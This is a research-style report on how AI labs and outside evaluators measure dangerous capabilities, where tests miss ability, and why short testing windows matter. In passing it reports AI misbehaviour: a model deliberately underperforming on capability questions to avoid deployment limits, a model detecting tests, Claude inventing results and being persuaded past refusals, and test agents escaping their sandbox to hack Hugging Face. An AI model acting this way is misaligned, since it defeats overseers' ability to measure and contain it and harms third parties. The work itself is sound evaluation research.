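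In a system card published the day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which was about where the company's research was heading rather than a single model. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic could not confidently conclude that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold days after METR estimated that progress at the company had roughly doubled.

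An earlier negative finding had also been very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that the factor was 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

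METR's review comes closer than any developer's revision to correcting an old rating. METR re-examined the same models and found the negative finding less secure than the public report suggested. However, it reinterpreted Anthropic's data without changing the elicitation. A difference of 0.03 in an uncertain estimate is also weak evidence of what any model can do.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the November decision, because METR could not share the predictions it had seen for future models, and the filing does not include the models' names or the expected acceleration. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk early. Anthropic has promised to publish more of its own analysis.

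### The causes of each revision

The table below sorts the upward revisions by cause. Most have more than one.

| Revision | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 to ASL-3 | Precaution | Stronger model |
| ChatGPT agent to High in biology and chemistry | Precaution | Better tools and a slightly stronger model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to High in hacking | Stronger model | Precaution |
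| Astra from possibly Critical to Critical | More testing of the same model | None stated |
| Anthropic to its AI research threshold | Forecast of stronger models | Faster progress already observed |

By giving a precautionary rating, a developer acknowledges that headroom may exist. The scores do not prove that the model has the ability, but the developer declines to rule it out. OpenAI gave such ratings in both biology and hacking, so precaution alone does not set either field apart.

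A rating can also change because the thresholds changed, even if the model didn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, introduced updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a September finding that a model was below one of these thresholds can't be compared directly with one from the spring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 developers and found that thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" and that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a lower standard unless developers record and explain it.

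Even the human scores that developers use for comparison can change. OpenAI's system cards from July 2025 and February 2026 both describe its virology test as 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, but the first gives an average human score of 40% and the second gives a median expert score of 22.1%. OpenAI may have changed the format or the marking, but a reader who compares only how far each model beat the human score would see progress that partly comes from the lower baseline.

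### How developers report elicitation

OpenAI's two system cards describe quite different conditions for each field.

| | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browsing in some tests | A Linux machine with security software | A command line, or code and experiment records |
| Attempts | No retries described | Best of 12 on competition tasks; any success in 16 on simulated networks | Usually one |
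| Refusals | A version trained not to refuse, or refusals counted as successes | None described | None described |

Models get the most help in hacking tests. Testers let them retry and let newer models condense their earlier work so that they can continue for longer. In 2025, OpenAI also gave models a rough plan or part of the solution in some hacking scenarios. No model could solve either of its two simulated networks with the plan alone, but three solved both with partial code. Such results show how far a model that scores zero without hints is from success.

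OpenAI counts only the first attempt on most of its AI research tests, although a company can run many attempts and test the results. The conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High in AI research therefore relied on less elicitation than the model's hacking rating did. OpenAI's test of real research problems also has only 20 tasks, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

The correction for refusals is strongest in biology. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 30% of the questions, and GPT-5.3-Codex to 8.3%. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when it sets a rating, so they cannot hide a dangerous ability. The correction does not account for abilities that appear only with better tools, and OpenAI switched off browsing for the protocol test in February 2026 so the model could not look up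 answers.

A model can also underperform without refusing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Counting refusals as successes would not correct for this, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

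Neither card gives a token budget for OpenAI's own tests, even though experiments have shown that the budget has a large effect on hacking scores. Irregular did report its turn limit, and it restarted agents that gave up early or asked for hints.

Anthropic's reporting raises similar problems. For CB-2, it asked teams of experts to work on demanding biological projects with the model. No team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility with Mythos 5.2, according to results quoted by thezvi. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of them caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. Better software could therefore have raised the scores behind the negative finding, although Anthropic also found repeated failures of judgement that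 it might not fix. thezvi also points out that it is unclear what score would have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic compared the hacking ability of Mythos 5.2 with that of the older Opus 5.5, and disabled Opus's safeguards so that refusals couldn't make it look weaker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities and Opus 81.3%. But Mythos was more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

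### Whether more revisions mean more headroom

Hacking is the only field in the table where one developer crossed two thresholds. It would be tempting to infer that hacking tests hide the most ability, but hidden ability delays a revision rather than causing one. Suppose that a model's ability starts at a₀ and grows by g points a month, and that tests miss h points of it. The measured score reaches a threshold T after

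(T + h − a₀) / g

months. If ability starts at 50 and grows by 2 points a month, perfect tests would show it crossing thresholds of 60 and 80 after 5 and 15 months. Tests that miss 10 points would show the crossings after 10 and 20 months. Over a year and a half, the field with more headroom would have one revision instead of two.

Headroom leads to extra revisions only when it shrinks. If testers in this example gradually recovered all 10 points over 18 months, both crossings would fall within that period. A burst of revisions could therefore mean that testers had found hidden ability, but rapid progress could produce the same pattern.

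Hacking ability clearly improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In July 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could solve its two simulated networks without partial code, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later passed both. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to condense its own history during long tasks. A scaffold that did the same for GPT-5 might have achieved part of the gain, so some of it may have been headroom.

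OpenAI also paid closer attention to hacking as its models improved, replacing easy competition tasks and adding simulated networks. Its biology reports became shorter after the first High rating. The ChatGPT agent card lists seven kinds of biology evaluation, while the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was mainly for coding, lists four. A developer that has already applied the High safeguards has less reason to test thoroughly until a model approaches Critical.

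Ratings also depend on how developers set their thresholds. OpenAI rated every major model from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so improvements within that range did not change the rating. OpenAI and Anthropic could also rate the same model differently in AI research. OpenAI sets High at the level of a capable mid-career research engineer, while faster progress can meet Anthropic's threshold even if no model could replace its staff.

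Risk ratings for AI research may have gone unrevised for so long because the threshold was demanding, because the models really were below it, or because the tests missed much of what the models could do. The lack of revisions therefore does not show that the tests had little headroom.

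## Short testing periods before release

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and four weeks with a model before its release. That is enough time to run a question set many times, but barely enough for one round of open-ended AI research and too little for a laboratory trial. The main constraint is the time people need to find out why an agent failed, repair the scaffold and run it again. Short testing periods therefore probably hide more ability in hacking and AI research than in written tests of biology and chemistry. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. By late November the companies had granted part of it, mostly for questions other than hacking or weapons.

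### How long evaluators have had

The table below lists what evaluators and developers have made public about particular releases. The rows on METR come from its own reports. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The rows on joint testing by the US and UK institutes come from two summaries by the US standards agency NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point during training.

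| Release | Evaluator | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US and UK institutes | "A limited period" | Not stated |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK institutes | "A limited period" | A pre-release version |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Not stated |
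| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | One week or less | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR (2026) | Ten business days | Not stated |

Only the GPT-5 testing window clearly reaches 20 business days, the length described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders have rarely received access more than a few weeks before launch.

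Evaluators have attached strong caveats to short pre-release tests. In their technical report on o1, the US and UK institutes call their findings preliminary and partial, and warn that an updated version of the model might give different results (NIST, 2024). METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not put a confident upper limit on their ability. A little work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR also describes its five-task test of Opus 5.5 as preliminary.

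Even in its four weeks with GPT-5, METR assessed only whether the model could act dangerously on its own, for example by automating AI research. It did not assess misuse or help with biological and chemical weapons.

Many releases get no such report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. It lists none between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. During that period, OpenAI first rated a model High in hacking and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR did estimate time horizons for some models from those months.

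Press reports suggest that developers' own staff have also had little time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days allowed for o3 with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources also described the testing as less thorough, though some of the reduction in time may be harmless because testers in 2025 could reuse methods that did not exist when GPT-4 arrived.

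### Rounds of testing in a two-week window

Elicitation proceeds in rounds, in which testers run the model, read the failures, repair whatever looks fixable and run it again. If the testing period lasts W days and a round takes c days, testers get about W/c rounds. More compute shortens part of each round by letting them run attempts in parallel, but they still have to see a fault before they can repair it.

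The number of requests that a developer lets an evaluator send at once can matter more than the evaluator's budget. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times takes 355 runs, which would cost only about $3,550 at AISI's average price per run. If each run took six hours, the longer of the two time limits reported for ExploitGym, the suite would need 2,130 hours of running time. That is 89 days with one run at a time, 4.4 days with 20 at a time and 21 hours with 100 at a time.

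Testers then have to work out why runs failed. For its evaluation of GPT-4o, METR sorted 152 failed runs into "real", "spurious" and "tradeoff" mistakes. At an assumed 15 minutes per run, this would take one person 38 hours, or nearly half of ten working days. Long hacking runs produce longer records, and testers must also check successful runs for cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, how METR treated cheating changed the result more than any other choice it described.

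Ten business days starting on a Monday span 12 calendar days. The table below shows the estimated number of complete rounds that fit in that time, assuming hacking runs are done 100 at a time, a few people read the failures, and the tests already exist.

| Test | Time for one round | Complete rounds in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Written biology or chemistry questions | A day or less | 12 or more |
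| Long hacking tasks | About 3 days | 4 |
| AI research tasks with automatic scores | 2 to 3 days | 4 to 6 |
| Open-ended AI research | About 9 days, including expert review | 1 |
| Laboratory trial with novices | At least 8 weeks | 0 |

Extending the testing window to 20 business days would leave enough time for two rounds of open-ended research but not for a laboratory trial. Trial results are therefore always for an older model, and a developer has to use proxies to judge the laboratory uplift from a new model it wants to release.

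AI research tasks vary a great deal in how well they fit into a short testing period. One of METR's five tasks for Opus 5.5 was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A single training run takes minutes, so an agent can try many ideas in a day. But human volunteers have needed 82 improvements since May 2024 to cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A few days of testing can show whether a model finds some of these gains, but reveal less about how far it could get with months of accumulated work. Each experiment also uses computing, which METR counts alongside the cost of the model and of human labour.

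The best evidence on how much extra rounds add comes from projects without a release deadline. Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF took five weeks. METR's re-run of KernelBench took about four engineer-weeks, so two people could have done it in ten business days only by working on it full time. Both projects found large headroom that would not have shown up in the first round. However, more time made little difference in Palisade's easier tournament.

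Written tests leave most of the testing period free. Testers could use that time to add literature search and calculation software, so a short testing period does not justify running a chemistry quiz without tools. But in hacking and open-ended research, even a well-run test may end while testers are still fixing the scaffold.

Charnock and colleagues similarly write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that failed. They expect such evaluations to find obvious dangers but give only a rough idea of a model's capabilities.

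### Ways to gain time

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators the model earlier, but the developer may still be training it. METR, for example, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Later training can add abilities, so a negative finding on an early version is weaker evidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly even within 20 business days. Longer access also takes up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Evaluators could sensibly build and repair the scaffold on an early checkpoint, then repeat only the finished test on the final version.

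Testers can also reuse a scaffold, or even a conclusion, from an earlier model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on its earlier assessment of GPT-5 because it considered the new model a low-risk incremental improvement. Reuse saves weeks if the models are similar, but it works badly if the new model can use tools or budgets that the old set-up does not provide. Kirgis and colleagues had the reverse problem when GPT-5.3 Codex could not work effectively in their chosen scaffold. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide to its own Codex scaffold, which takes little effort and spares outside testers some of the work of adapting a scaffold.

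Changing the test set-up between evaluations makes models harder to compare. In an online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one reader noted that o3 apparently had a limit of 16 million tokens per task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million, and asked whether this explained part of o3's lead. The reader also suspected that Claude submitted its answers long before reaching its limit, in which case the difference would not matter. Only re-running the older model can settle such questions, and a short testing period seldom leaves time for that.

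Tests after release have no deadline. The US institute's 2024 agreements with the two companies provided for access before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models to gather evidence on AI research. Project Naptime and the KernelBench re-run also tested public models.

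Tests run after release come too late to inform the release decision, and a developer cannot recall open weights. Charnock and colleagues add that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits can prevent testers from collecting enough runs. Both problems are worst for biology and hacking, where the safeguards are strictest. Developers could remove both problems by giving approved evaluators a version without refusals after release as well as before.

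### Promises of deeper access in 2026

Evaluators who work inside a company could avoid the deadline by starting before a model is finished and continuing after its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most earlier outside tests had used model checkpoints through an API, which lets evaluators send requests but not see the developer's live internal systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Both companies also said evaluators should be able to publish independently. But as of 5 October, both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and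 that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said it redacts confidential information.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

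Biology has received much less outside testing. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reviewer can spot weak elicitation in a written report, but has to run the model to measure how much ability the original test missed.

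OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

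thezvi considers all four evaluators good choices but argues that the access falls well short of an employee's, since the engagements are short, exclude the company's internal chat and limit whom the evaluators may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. For the question of headroom, the subject matters more than the length. All four assessments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. Even if they go perfectly, they may reveal little about hidden ability in hacking, biology or chemistry.

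Independence is another weak point. Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR takes no payment, although developers supply access and tokens.

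Nearly all of this is voluntary. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, but a developer could pass with a poorly elicited capability test if its published framework allowed one.

### Longer testing inside companies

A short period for outside testing would matter less if developers had already elicited their models well, because outside testers would then only need to confirm the developer's result. Developers have a model for months before release, can train it further, know which scaffold suits it and see how thousands of employees use it. Outside testers often do confirm the developer's result. METR found that its results for GPT-4.5 agreed with the internal ones OpenAI had shared, and Anthropic describes the outside testing of Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own conclusion on AI research.

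A negative result from an outside test adds reassurance only if that test can catch capable models that the developer's test misses. Suppose the developer's test misses 30% of capable models and the outside test misses 60%. If the misses are independent, both tests miss a capable model 18% of the time. If the model had a 30% chance of being capable before testing, two negative results lower that chance to about 7%. But outside testers with two weeks and the developer's scaffold may miss every capable model that the developer missed. The combined miss rate is then still 30%, and the chance that the model is capable is about 11%, the same as after the developer's test alone.

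Opus 5.5 offers a partial test of this argument. Anthropic reported in its September system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1 and weaknesses on long tasks in a ten-day evaluation, and considered the model unlikely to fully automate AI research. METR then estimated from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled. thezvi notes that the system card's estimate, six weeks earlier, had been at least 1.5 times.

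The longer study shows that more time and internal data can lead the same evaluator to a more worrying answer than a short test of one model. It does not prove the earlier tests wrong, because its wide range includes the earlier figure and it measured the pace of the whole company, including unreleased models, rather than the ability of Opus 5.5.

Longer testing periods would not fix some weaknesses of internal testing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an earlier Anthropic risk report, questions evidence from staff surveys because respondents find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. It also criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

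Employees' daily use helps expose hidden ability, so the case for relying on internal tests is probably strongest in AI research and weakest in biological and chemical weapons. Developers could strengthen that case in every field by publishing how many weeks their staff spent on elicitation and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

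## What use outside the tests has shown

After a release, people can work with a model for months, and some have more money and stronger motives than any evaluator. If they get it to do something that earlier tests suggested it couldn't, the tests had missed some headroom. Several such successes in hacking have become public, but most involved newer models, so they do not separate headroom from improvements in the models. The public record in biology, chemistry and AI research is much thinner, and a lack of known cases there is weaker evidence that models lack the ability.

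### Flaws in widely used software

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand called the vulnerability research that models did in Naptime "rather basic". About four months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown flaw of this kind in widely used software.

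Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that had scored close to zero on the buffer overflow tasks with Meta's original prompt. That score alone gave testers no reason to expect such a find. Google may have updated the model between the test and the discovery, but this is still the clearest public case of a model doing more in real use than it had in an earlier test.

The Big Sleep team also gave the agent an easier task than open-ended research. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that each change might have left unfixed. They thought this suited current models better because it gave them a definite starting point. Choosing a task that suits the model is a kind of elicitation that a benchmark with fixed tasks leaves out. But the agent still did some of the searching itself,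 since the flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it started from.

Google Project Zero then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team still called its results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

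In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped to identify another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. According to Techzine, Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing but could not find the flaw themselves. By July 2026, Big Sleep and a second tool, CodeMender, were checking changes to the Chrome browser's code every day. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the two tools stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May.

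It is difficult to tell how much of this later record is headroom, because the models were improving at the same time as the scaffold. In early 2026, the Chrome team built a new scaffold for Gemini, which found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The team then added a library of past flaws and a second agent that criticises the first agent's findings, and began scanning the code several times because results vary between runs. Google could separate the effect of the scaffold from that of better models by running an older Gemini model in the new scaffold, on old versions of Chrome that contain flaws it has since fixed.

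Outside researchers have also found many more flaws. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) attributes the increase to AI models that are better at finding vulnerabilities.

### Attacks on working systems

AISI's practice ranges are easier to attack than most real networks, so a high score on them might not mean that a model could attack a real network. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more realistic exercise, in which staff spent two weeks using frontier models to attack a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information a researcher should not see.

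One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it as suspicious.

AISI does not name the models, so nobody can compare the result with a particular earlier score. But recent models had already completed the much longer attack in The Last Ones, so a five-step attack is within the ability already shown on the ranges. The exercise suggests that scores on the ranges carry over at least partly to a real system. It gives little evidence that the ranges had missed an ability, although AISI expects that larger token budgets would have uncovered more problems.

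The exercise also supports the argument about automatic checks. When models only read the source code, they produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of the problems were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to start. Agents that worked inside the system could try an attack and see whether it succeeded.

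Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and put its own effort into building a scaffold that connected them to the model.

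Anthropic reports that its evaluations had already shown hacking ability doubling in six months, but the company was struck by how quickly attackers used that ability at scale. It does not name the version of Claude they used, so their results can't be compared with an exact earlier score. The closest public result is AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from 2025, whose progress on the cyber range The Last Ones stopped early. If the attackers' model was similar, it did much more with a purpose-built scaffold and human supervision than a test of an unaided agent would suggest, though the real targets may also have been easier than the range.

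The number of targets also matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into each target, independently of the others. It would fail all ten runs of a test about 35% of the time, and the testers might report that it could not do the task. An attacker who used the model on 30 targets would get into at least one about 96% of the time.

The campaign also revealed limits that a test score may not show. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's refusals were less of an obstacle because the attackers persuaded it that they were doing defensive security work.

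OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, had rated Sol High but below Critical in hacking. The company had found that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-protected targets.

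That negative finding came from fairly thorough elicitation. OpenAI gave Sol large computing budgets and let it spend several days looking for flaws in widely used software. Sol found credible flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete attack. OpenAI thought the main problem was poor judgement about which leads to pursue, rather than too narrow a search.

The incident makes this finding less reassuring but does not clearly refute it. A stronger model took part, so the incident does not show what Sol could have done alone. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face's systems were as well protected as the targets in OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* kept an updated version of Sol at High.

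Some outside commentators think the incident reflects progress that tests had already detected. The personal blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, argues that it required no more ability than Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were already known to have. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* similarly places Sol and Mythos far above the previous trend in hacking ability. Collaboration between agents might still be a source of headroom. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an analysis by METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents worked together, which a test of a single agent would not measure.

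### Announced successes and unreported failures

Companies announce successes and rarely mention failed attempts. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve flaws announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE was also credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws catalogued in 2025. These figures measure the system's share of the flaws that somebody found, not how often its searches succeeded.

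If 100 teams each ran 50 searches with a 0.2% chance of success per search, they would make about ten discoveries and fail about 4,990 times. If they announced only the discoveries, the public might conclude that the method was reliable.

One confirmed success refutes a claim that a model can never do something, but it does not show how many percentage points of headroom the model has, because that requires a success rate under known conditions. Google's SQLite announcement, for example, describes one successful run but does not give the number of failed runs. The espionage report is more useful because it gives the approximate number of targets. AISI's exercise is also useful because it describes false alarms and costs.

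Announcements can also make a model look more independent than it was. According to Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025), a Google spokesperson said in August 2025 that Big Sleep had found and reproduced each security flaw without human help, but that an expert checked the findings before Google reported them. That check may have removed mistakes that would have counted against the agent in a test.

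Spies who succeed, by contrast, have good reason to keep quiet, so the public mostly learns about attacks that somebody detects. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and no developer can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. The public record therefore probably makes defensive tools look more reliable than they are and leaves out some successful attacks.

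### The thinner record in biology, chemistry and AI research

There appears to be no public case of biological or chemical weapons misuse comparable to the espionage campaign. The evidence comes almost entirely from tests, trials with volunteers and legitimate research. For example, SecureBio concluded from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. But OpenAI found that Sol scored 43.5% on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the 54% threshold for strong expert performance. Without a record of real use, it is unclear which result is the better guide.

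Successes in hacking are more likely to leave public traces than successes in biology or chemistry. Google, for example, publicly documents every security flaw that reaches the main version of Chrome, whoever found it. No similar public record exists for dangerous plans in biology or chemistry. A researcher, developer or government that found a model could produce such a plan would have good reason to keep it secret. Few people try to make biological or chemical weapons, and those who do still have to obtain materials and do the physical work. If a model gives someone a correct plan but they fail in the laboratory, the model's contribution may never become known.

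The earlier formula for negative findings can also be applied to silence. Let N be the number of serious attempts, q the chance that each succeeds if the model is capable, and v the chance that a success becomes public. If attempts are independent, the chance of hearing nothing about a capable model is

(1 − qv)^N.

This replaces the miss rate m in the earlier formula. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a 30% prior probability that the model is capable.

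| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 1,000 | 3 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a success becomes public | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of silence if the model is capable | 14% | 86% |
| Chance that the model is capable, after silence | 5% | 27% |

In the example, silence lowers the estimate from 30% to 5% in hacking but only to 27% in biology, mainly because so few people try in biology. This is despite the assumptions that a biological success is more likely to become public and that each attempt is more likely to work. The same reasoning probably applies to chemical weapons. However, silence is not evidence of hidden ability either, since there would also be silence if models were of no help.

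In AI research, by contrast, attempts are plentiful, but the most capable systems and the best scaffolds are often inside companies that treat their methods as trade secrets. A lack of public breakthroughs may therefore reflect what companies disclose more than what their models can do, as METR's investigation at Anthropic suggested.
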